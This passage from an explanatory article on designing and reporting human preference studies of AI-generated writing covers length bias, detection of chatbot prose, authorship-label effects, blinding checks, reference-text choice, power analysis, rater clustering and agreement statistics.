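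To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues split it into two parts. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else:

before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L

after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 13.3 points for L and leaves 7.0 for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

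The equations assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. They also assume that nothing else changed, which is harder to believe. A model that has to turn 1,100 words into 1,900 may add useful analysis or padding. Length's share falls to 53% if the rewriting itself gained the weaker answer five points, and rises to 78% if padding lost it five.

Even if the 66% figure is correct, it doesn't necessarily show bias. Yang and colleagues point out that a legal memo that covers more exceptions is usually both longer and more useful. However, the size of the length difference hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the intended answer 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). They seem to have followed a rule of thumb more than they carefully weighed the extra content, although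 some of the longest answers may have made them impatient.

### Matching, adjusting or testing for length

The simplest way to keep length from swaying raters is to compare texts of the same length, as the encyclopedia study does. This assumes that both writers can write well at that length. A model that has to write 1,500 words about a minor canal lock may pad an article that needed only 600. Matching lengths also means that the comparison no longer tests whether a writer knows when to stop. Choosing reference articles that already have about 1,500 words is better than cutting longer ones, because a cut can remove a paragraph that readers need to understand the rest.

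Researchers can also leave the lengths alone and adjust the result. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model of pairwise choices with a term for the difference in length. In a simple version, a text wins with probability

s(d + c × x)

where s is the logistic function used earlier, d is the difference in quality, x is the difference in length and c is the rater's taste for length. *Skewed Score* estimates a separate c for each rater. Suppose the model's articles were 300 words longer than the reference articles, and every extra 100 words added 0.1 to the score. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a score of 0.85. Taking away 0.3 leaves 0.55, or a win rate of about 63%.

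This adjustment assumes that each extra word has the same effect, which the lawyers' choices give some reason to doubt. It treats length as separate from quality, so it removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. It also needs enough pairs in which the model's text is shorter. Length and intended quality almost always went together in Yang and colleagues' original data, so no calculation could have reliably separated them.

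A third option is to test whether length affected the raters' choices. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues gave a small model extra training in writing stories. Three raters with creative writing experience compared its stories with those of the version without that training in 500 pairs, and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. Win rates for the trained model's longer and shorter stories did not differ significantly. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its expected random error, was −1.01, and values between −1.96 and 1.96 count as no significant difference.

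That test can detect an effect of length only if the study is large enough and the lengths vary. If half of the 500 stories counted as long and half as short, even a seven-point gap between their win rates would not have been significant. One of the prompts asked for 1,000 words, and the two stories had 1,042 and 1,014, so raters had little reason to react to length. The result is reassuring about that study but weak evidence that people ignore length.

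Matching is the best choice for the encyclopedia study because the researchers control what the model writes. They could then use the adjustment to check whether any small remaining differences affected the result.

### Who recognises a chatbot's prose?

Matching the lengths won't disguise a recognisable style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a model had written each one. The human articles came from publications such as National Geographic. For each, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The results for the first 60 articles were:

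| | Five frequent users of language models for writing | Four people who rarely or never used them for writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | about 4% | about 52% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The second group's accuracy was close to chance, but its members were almost as confident as the first group. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to hide their origin.

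The frequent users noticed words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains". The others often relied on poor clues, such as fancy vocabulary or a neutral tone.

These percentages come from only nine people, so they don't describe readers in general. The researchers recruited four of the frequent users because they resembled one who had done very well. Even among these five frequent users, one identified none of the humanized articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, while the other four caught at least 87%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may be harder to recognise.

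Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that raters can't tell which article is AI-written, even though the Mechanical Turk workers in Clark and colleagues' study couldn't tell human text from AI text. Raters in a pairwise comparison also see the human and AI articles side by side, an advantage these readers lacked. Editors and copywriters who use chatbots at work may be especially hard to blind, and a study might hire them as expert readers.

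### Disliking the prose or disliking the machine

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned model's and none of the human ones. In the comparisons with prompted models, the odds of an expert choosing an excerpt for its writing quality were about one-seventh as high at the top of the detection scale as at the bottom. General readers didn't penalise detectable excerpts, and fine-tuning greatly weakened the penalty among experts.

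The detector flagged nearly every AI excerpt and no human ones, so its score is almost the same as a label for whether AI or a human wrote the excerpt. The factor of 7 is close to what the experts' overall preference for human writing would give, since their odds ratio was 0.13 and 1 / 0.13 is about 7.7. The detector result therefore adds little to what the votes had already shown, and it doesn't establish that the experts recognised AI writing and voted against it.

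The experts may also have disliked the same features that revealed the excerpts as machine-written. In the researchers' analysis, measurable features of style, particularly clichés, explained about 16% of the link between detecting machine writing and rejecting it. The study should count a rater's dislike of clichés, which is a judgement about the writing, but it is supposed to keep out prejudice against an article because a machine wrote it. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its author.

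### Changing only the label

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings dropped by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty.

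In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested the effect of authorship labels in a pairwise comparison. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of them. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the intended style. Thirteen language models did the same task.

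| Labels on the two passages | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, the AI passages lost 7.5 points when they were correctly labeled, enough to remove their lead. The effect on model judges was much larger, which is another reason to hide authors' names from them. But the human label also named Queneau, so some people may have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with more neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only with model judges. Raters were also judging how well the passages matched a style, and labels may matter more or less when people judge overall quality.

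A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for naming Claude as the author. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two 200-word stories, both written by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. But the typical estimate of how long the story had taken to write was 148 minutes with the human author's name and 6 minutes with Claude's.

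This is consistent with the larger set of experiments. The stories credited to Claude scored about 4% lower than those credited to a person, and the study was too small to distinguish that gap from either zero or 6.2%. People who felt less positive about AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude, so some raters can be prejudiced even when the average gap is near zero.

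The text can matter more than the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), AI-written advice scored 4.05 for quality and human-written advice 3.46, regardless of label. A human label raised the average score from 3.60 to 3.91, a difference about half as large. Martin Abel found that 654 people rated a short story lower when it carried an AI label, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. The penalty may therefore affect what people say more than what they do, which is still a problem for preference studies because they record what people say.

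Doubts about accuracy may also sway raters, because readers care whether encyclopedia articles are true. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), British adults who saw an AI label on an article considered it less accurate. A rater who suspects that a chatbot wrote one of the Suez Canal articles might distrust its dates and then call it worse written.

The 7.5-point drop in Haverals and Martin's study is about 0.30 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A drop of that size would lower a true win rate of 70% in the encyclopedia study to about 63% if every rater knew which article was the model's, and to about 68% if only a third knew. These rough estimates assume that a private suspicion sways raters as much as a printed label does, but its effect may well be weaker.

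### Checking whether raters were blind

Removing the authors' names doesn't blind raters who can recognise a chatbot's style. The usual check is to ask raters afterwards which article they think came from a model. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked, but a rate like 80% means something in the articles revealed which was which.

But raters may base their guess on which article they prefer. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people tended to assume the more readable text was human, though they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Suppose the raters in the encyclopedia study can't tell which article is human and assume it is the one they liked better. They will then be right whenever the human article wins, so if it wins 30% of the time, they will be right 30% of the time. If it wins 70% of the time, they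 will be right 70% of the time, and the blinding will seem to have failed even though they didn't recognise either article's source.

For the same reason, comparing the articles' win rates between raters who guessed correctly and those who didn't isn't enough. Correct guessers may have favoured the human article because they recognised the model's, or they may have guessed that a human wrote whichever article they preferred.

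Raters don't always reject writing they recognize as AI-generated, either. By majority vote, the students in *Too Good to Be Real?* thought the AI answer looked less human in 93.3% of pairs, but they preferred it in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on the same page, and the researchers acknowledge that one may have influenced the other. A student who has just judged an answer artificial might be less willing to endorse it, or might try to be fair and overcompensate.

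Raters in the encyclopedia study should therefore answer the question about the source only after finishing all ten pairs. Asking after the first pair would lead them to spend the other nine trying to spot the AI writing. Haverals and Martin went further and did not mention AI in the instructions for their unlabelled group. Raters should then learn about the AI articles when the study ends.

It would also help to have a second group guess which article the model wrote, without choosing the better one. Their tastes can still influence their guesses, but they won't have just committed to a preference. If they can't tell the articles apart, the main raters probably couldn't either. If they can, asking them how they recognized the model's article will show whether the problem is the prose itself or something the researchers can fix, such as a stray heading style.

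The researchers shouldn't rewrite the model's sentences to sound more human, because raters would then be judging a different article. In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent users of language models still recognized AI text after it had been paraphrased.

### Polish, padding and layout

Smooth writing can hide how little an article says. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. From the answers they listed seven kinds of fault, covering relevance, density of information, factual errors, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each was slop, and marked the faults.

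Irrelevant material was the best predictor of the label, followed by low density and an unsuitable tone. For example, all three editors marked a passage about Roman doctors repairing gladiators' faces as irrelevant. Such a passage can be grammatical, clear and pleasant to read, so a rater who judges sentence by sentence may not object to it.

The editors often highlighted the same passages but barely agreed on which texts were slop overall, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when a label is uncommon, and the editors called about a third of the texts slop, but their disagreement is still striking because they had discussed the guide together. Human writing can read as slop too, so a rater who dislikes padding isn't necessarily prejudiced against AI.

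Noticing such faults takes time. In the pilot, the editors spent 10 to 15 minutes on each article, at an average length of 871 words, because they marked individual passages. At that pace, reading the two articles in one encyclopedia comparison would take roughly 35 to 50 minutes, but the study allows 12.5. Raters who read each article once are more likely to notice that it flows well than that a paragraph adds nothing.

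But looking thorough is only part of why people choose AI text. When *Too Good to Be Real?* asked models for more popular answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The study then removed unnecessary explanation from some AI answers, which made those from one model, DeepSeek, 29% shorter on average. The revised answers won 67.4% of their comparisons with real users' answers, against 60.4% for the unrevised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the answers needed the extra explanation to win.

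Layout is easier to control than padding. Researchers can give both articles the same typeface, spacing and heading style, and remove bold keywords and coloured boxes. Subheadings and lists are harder to control because they can be decoration or real organisation. Turning a list of canal tolls into a paragraph could make a good article worse. A sensible rule is to standardise how headings and lists look but leave them where the writer put them.

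### When the reference article is weak

Even if all these controls worked perfectly, the win rate could still mislead because it depends on which articles the model's articles are compared with. Careful, unbiased raters will prefer a mediocre article by a model to a bad one by a person.

Motwani and colleagues compared their trained model with other models, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. It won 73.9% of its comparisons with the untrained version of itself, 40.0% against a model twice its size, and 27.9% against one more than three times its size. The same model can therefore look like a strong or a weak writer depending on its opponent.

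The human writing used for comparison varies at least as much. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* used texts by trained writers at leading programmes. *Too Good to Be Real?* used ordinary forum answers from four levels of popularity, so some may have been answers that few users liked. A 60% win rate against the forum answers is a much smaller achievement than the same rate against the trained writers.

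When a model is compared with Wikipedia, the choice of Wikipedia articles could decide which side wins. Suppose raters prefer the model's article to a typical Wikipedia article 70% of the time, and prefer an article with Good Article status to a typical one 75% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the model is 0.85 ahead of typical articles and Good Articles are 1.10 ahead, so the model should beat Good Articles only about 44% of the time.

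A few very poor references can also inflate an average. If 30 of the 100 human articles are neglected pages that the model beats 95% of the time, and it beats the other 70 articles 59% of the time, the overall win rate is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 59% ≈ 70%

The model's lead over the decent human-written articles is modest, but the total alone makes it look large.

References can also be unusually strong. Several editors may have revised a Good Article over months, so a model that loses to it might still write better than most people could in an afternoon. Researchers should compare the model with Wikipedia's weakest pages if they claim it could replace them, and with articles by good encyclopedia writers if they claim it writes as well as those writers do.

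In either case, they should choose the references by a rule set before they see the model's articles. They could also add some pairs of human-written articles, one from the reference set and one with Good Article status. If raters prefer the Good Article in nearly all of these pairs, the model's articles have been compared with weak writing.

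## How many judgements are enough, and what should a study report?

Suppose raters in the encyclopedia study chose the model's article in 180 of the 300 comparisons, a win rate of 60%. Raters with no preference would sometimes produce a lead that large by chance, and more often in a smaller study.

### Telling 60% from 50%

Researchers can calculate in advance how many judgements they need, which is called a power analysis. They first choose two error rates. A 5% significance level means that if raters have no preference, the study will wrongly report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the preference is real and as large as expected, the study will detect it 80% of the time. For a true win rate p, the number of independent judgements needed is

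n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. For a win rate of 60%, this gives

n = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.1² ≈ 194

| True win rate | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many judgements. Higher power also requires more judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own medical answers, needed about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65% with 90% power.

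A study that is too small can miss a real preference or exaggerate one. With 50 independent judgements, the win rate has to reach about 64% to count as significant, so if the true rate is 60%, every significant result in the model's favour overstates it. Few papers report low power, but *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether legal sentences keep their meaning, reported a power of 0.33 for comparing its two best measures, which means that such a comparison would miss a real difference two times out of three.

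Fifty articles may be enough to compare two summarization models when one is far better, but not when they are close. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had people rank news summaries by three models, using 100 articles from each of three sources. Samples of 50 drawn from these articles gave the same winners as the full sets. But matching the full set doesn't show that the full set was right, and one of the winners had led by just 54% to 46%. By the formula above, establishing a lead that small takes about 1,200 independent judgements.

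### Three votes on the same pair

If the 300 judgements in the encyclopedia study were independent, the 95% interval for the win rate would be

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 60% ± 5.5 points

or 54.5% to 65.5%. But three raters judged each pair. If the model's article on the Suez Canal is unusually good, all three will probably choose it, so the second and third votes add less than votes on new pairs would. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes the usual correction, which comes from survey research:

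design effect = 1 + ρ × (k − 1)

Here k is the number of raters per pair, and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same pair. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so the 300 judgements are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √1.8 and runs from 52.6% to 67.4%. The model is still ahead, but the study had only about a 74% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

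When raters choose between a model's article and a reference article, ρ is nearly the same as kappa. Studies A and B in the first section both had a win rate of 70%, but kappa was 0.52 in study A and 0 in study B. The 95% interval for the win rate is 62.5% to 77.5% in study A and 64.8% to 75.2% in study B. The interval is narrower in study B, where raters agreed less, because judgements from raters who agree about a pair provide partly the same information.

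Researchers can make this correction without knowing ρ by calculating the model's share of the votes in each pair, then working out the interval from those 100 shares. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a similar correction for automatic tests in which several questions concern the same passage. On one reading test, the corrected standard error, which measures the typical size of random error, was three times the uncorrected one.

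### Extra pairs or extra raters?

With N pairs and k raters per pair, the standard error of the win rate is

√( p(1 − p) / N × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k] )

Adding raters shrinks only the second term in the square brackets, while adding pairs shrinks the whole expression. The table uses a win rate of 60% and a ρ of 0.4.

| Pairs | Raters per pair | Judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±7.4 points |
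| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±5.5 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | ±6.8 points |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | ±5.3 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | ±6.2 points |

Doubling the number of raters barely narrows the interval for 100 pairs, and even an unlimited number couldn't bring it below about ±6.1 points. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used the same reasoning to plan a study with two raters per item. At a correlation of 0.5 between raters, the second rater removes only a quarter of the variance.

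The encyclopedia study needs 117 pairs instead of 100 to reach 80% power with three raters per pair. The 51 extra judgements would cost about $210 at $4.13 each, and someone would have to prepare 34 more articles. Having one rater judge each of 300 pairs would give a more precise win rate, but nobody could measure agreement between raters. A sensible compromise is to have one rater judge most pairs and three or more judge a random subset.

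*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than spreading them over more items. The paper compares how well two models reproduce people's responses, and some measures of this need a good estimate of how people divide on each item. A win rate doesn't need that estimate, because it is an average over all the pairs. Researchers who want to know which articles divide readers should pay for more raters per pair, but those who only want the win rate should usually pay for more pairs.

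### When a few people do all the judging

Judgements can also cluster by rater. Someone who likes the style of chatbots will tend to favour the model's article in all ten of their pairs. If each rater judges m pairs, the design effect becomes approximately

1 + ρ(pair) × (k − 1) + ρ(rater) × (m − 1)

Suppose ρ(rater) is only 0.05, which means that raters' personal win rates typically differ from the average by about 11 points. For the same 300 judgements, the results are:

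| Raters | Pairs judged by each | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2.25 | 51.7% to 68.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 3.25 | 50.0% to 70.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 6.75 | 45.6% to 74.4% |

If the same three people judge all 100 pairs, the study can describe what those three prefer, but it provides little evidence about readers in general. Even the last interval is probably too narrow, because corrections of this kind tend to understate the error when there are few groups. *GYROval* mentions a usual minimum of about 50 groups.

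In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating comparisons between models. They resampled real ratings, with and without keeping track of who gave each one. In one of the datasets, the same people rated batches of 20 social media comments for toxicity. When the simulation kept those batches together, some comparisons needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to reach significance. These ratings were toxicity labels rather than choices between articles, but the mechanism is the same whenever one person gives many answers.

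Researchers can do these calculations with software such as *evalci* (2026), which offers both power analysis and standard errors that allow for clusters.

### Reading an agreement figure

With 5,651 pairs of AI research reports and three expert raters for each pair, the dataset from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is large enough to estimate agreement precisely. Two raters of the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Because AI systems wrote both reports and the reports were labelled at random, chance agreement was 50%, which makes kappa 0.428, with a 95% interval of 0.412 to 0.444. Many papers call a kappa in this range "moderate", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that researchers don't universally accept such thresholds. Kappa varied by topic, from 0.503 for law and regulation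 to 0.348 for the arts.

The study's design affected the figure too. The researchers showed raters only the two best reports for each query, which made the choices harder. But they reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4, and paused and retrained raters who did badly on pairs with known answers. Both measures probably raised agreement.

These numbers could arise if every rater picks the better report 83% of the time on every pair, or if raters always agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Both cases give 71.4% agreement and about 57% unanimous pairs, so a study with three raters per pair can't distinguish them.

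The difference matters because the researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model that learns to predict these preferences. Their own model matched the majority choice in 65.7% of test pairs. They are right about the limit in the coin-flipping situation, where even a perfect model would match the majority only 71.4% of the time. But if every rater is 83% accurate, the majority of three is right about 92% of the time, and a perfect model could match it that often. James also warns against treating agreement between people as a strict upper limit.

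### Majority votes and discarded pairs

Researchers often reduce three votes to one verdict per pair. This can change the win rate a great deal, as studies A and B show:

| How the researchers count | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 70% | 70% |
| Majority verdict in each pair | 70% | 79% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 79% of 70 pairs | 92% of 37 pairs |

Majority voting magnified the mild preference of study B's raters. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to the model in every pair, the model wins a majority in about 65% of pairs with three raters and about 98% with 101 raters. The share of all votes measures how often a reader prefers the model's article, whereas the majority verdict measures how often most readers do, so both can be correct.

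Dropping pairs on which raters disagreed is harder to defend, because it inflates the winner's lead, just as dropping a single rater's inconsistent choices does. It would have removed 42% of the pairs in the research-report dataset.

Dropping a few pairs distorts the result only slightly. Chien and colleagues had two raters judge each of 300 pairs of news articles, and excluded the 17 on which the raters disagreed or at least one declared a tie. If a system had won 170 of the remaining 283 pairs, its win rate would be 60.1%. Counting the 17 as half-wins would change that to 59.5%. Researchers can avoid the problem by using every vote for the main result and reporting how many pairs split two to one.

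### Ranking systems and checking measures

A large study can still support the wrong conclusion if researchers use overall preferences to check something more specific. Hwang and colleagues examined this problem with ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model scores research reports on four measures: relevance, coverage of the expected points, whether the citations support the claims, and whether the claims have enough support.

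They first compared the benchmark's ranking of six AI systems with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.40 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For individual pairs of reports, it was only 0.25. The average scores were therefore a better guide to people's preferred system than the individual scores were to their preferred report. When the researchers kept only the judgements on which experts agreed, the two figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36. Dropping disagreements can therefore make a benchmark, as well as a model, look better than it is.

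With only six systems, a few swaps in rank can change the correlation considerably. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised it from 0.40 to 0.70. The result therefore supports the claim that rankings are more dependable than individual verdicts more strongly than it supports the claim that this benchmark ranks systems well.

The separate measures matched the experts' overall choices less often, at 34.5% for the benchmark's relevance score and 47.3% for its coverage score. Two experts matched each other 55.0% of the time. The low figures don't prove that the scores were bad, because an expert may prefer one report for its citations even though the other covers more.

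Hwang and colleagues then had experts judge pairs on each measure directly, using questions close to their own fields. The coverage score matched the experts' overall preferences in 25% of these pairs, but matched their judgements of coverage in 58%. For whether citations supported the claims, agreement fell from 53% to 50%. With only 60 pairs from 20 questions, small differences mean little, but the gain for coverage is too large to dismiss.

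If the encyclopedia study's researchers had software that scored clarity, they should compare its scores with raters' answers about clarity. A 60% win rate for the model's articles wouldn't show whether the software scored clarity accurately.

The order of systems also becomes stable before the gaps between their scores do. In pairwise comparisons of synthetic speech, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that 100 to 200 raters were enough for a stable order. Beyond that point, adding sentences mainly reduced the uncertainty in the scores.

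### What papers leave out

Most papers don't give readers enough information to check any of this. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Only 29% of them gave any information about payment, and only 9% reported statistical metrics. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median sample was 170 and the median number of raters was three. If the 170 were independent pairwise judgements, a study would have about a 75% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. With only three raters, the chance would usually be lower. This is only a rough guide, because not all the papers used pairwise comparison.

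Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each paper, and the median paper reported seven. They gave credit for even brief mentions, so actual reporting may be worse. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did a broader survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as people matched each other.

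Most papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample reported how they recruited people (90.4%) and how many items those people judged (86.0%). Far fewer reported training (18.7%) or language proficiency (24.0%), or released the guidelines (34.1%). In Mei and colleagues' sample, 65% of papers did not report the recruitment platform. The two results are compatible, because a paper can report that it used students or crowd workers without reporting where it found them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mentioned human judgement in the title or abstract, which may make reporting look better than it is.

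Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that used them to build datasets. That is worrying because a paper's main claim may depend on the evaluation. A checklist for authors, introduced in 2022, produced no clear jump in reporting. Reporting had already been improving, and improved more slowly afterwards.

A study that leaves out details wasn't necessarily careless, but the basic facts take little space. Mei and colleagues describe their own study in one paragraph, which they offer as a template. That paragraph gives a kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions, while the main text gives 0.51. Small slips like this are easy to make, and readers can't easily resolve them without the underlying data.

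### What to publish

The researchers in the encyclopedia study should publish:

- Both articles in every pair, exactly as raters saw them, with the rules for choosing the reference articles and removing the citations.
- How they recruited, screened and trained the raters, the fee per pair, and the hourly pay based on measured times.
- The full instructions and the exact question, including whether raters could declare a tie. In Shaib and colleagues' study of summaries, one model beat GPT-4 only 21% of the time overall, but 76% of the time when the question was which summary best captured the main details.
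- A table with one row for each judgement, showing the pair, an anonymous rater number, which article came first and which was on the left, the raw choice, the time taken and the rationale.
- The planned sample size and the reasons for it.
- The win rate from all the votes, with an interval that allows for clustering by pair and by rater, alongside the agreement and the number of split pairs.
- Every exclusion, the rule behind it, and the win rate with and without the excluded judgements.
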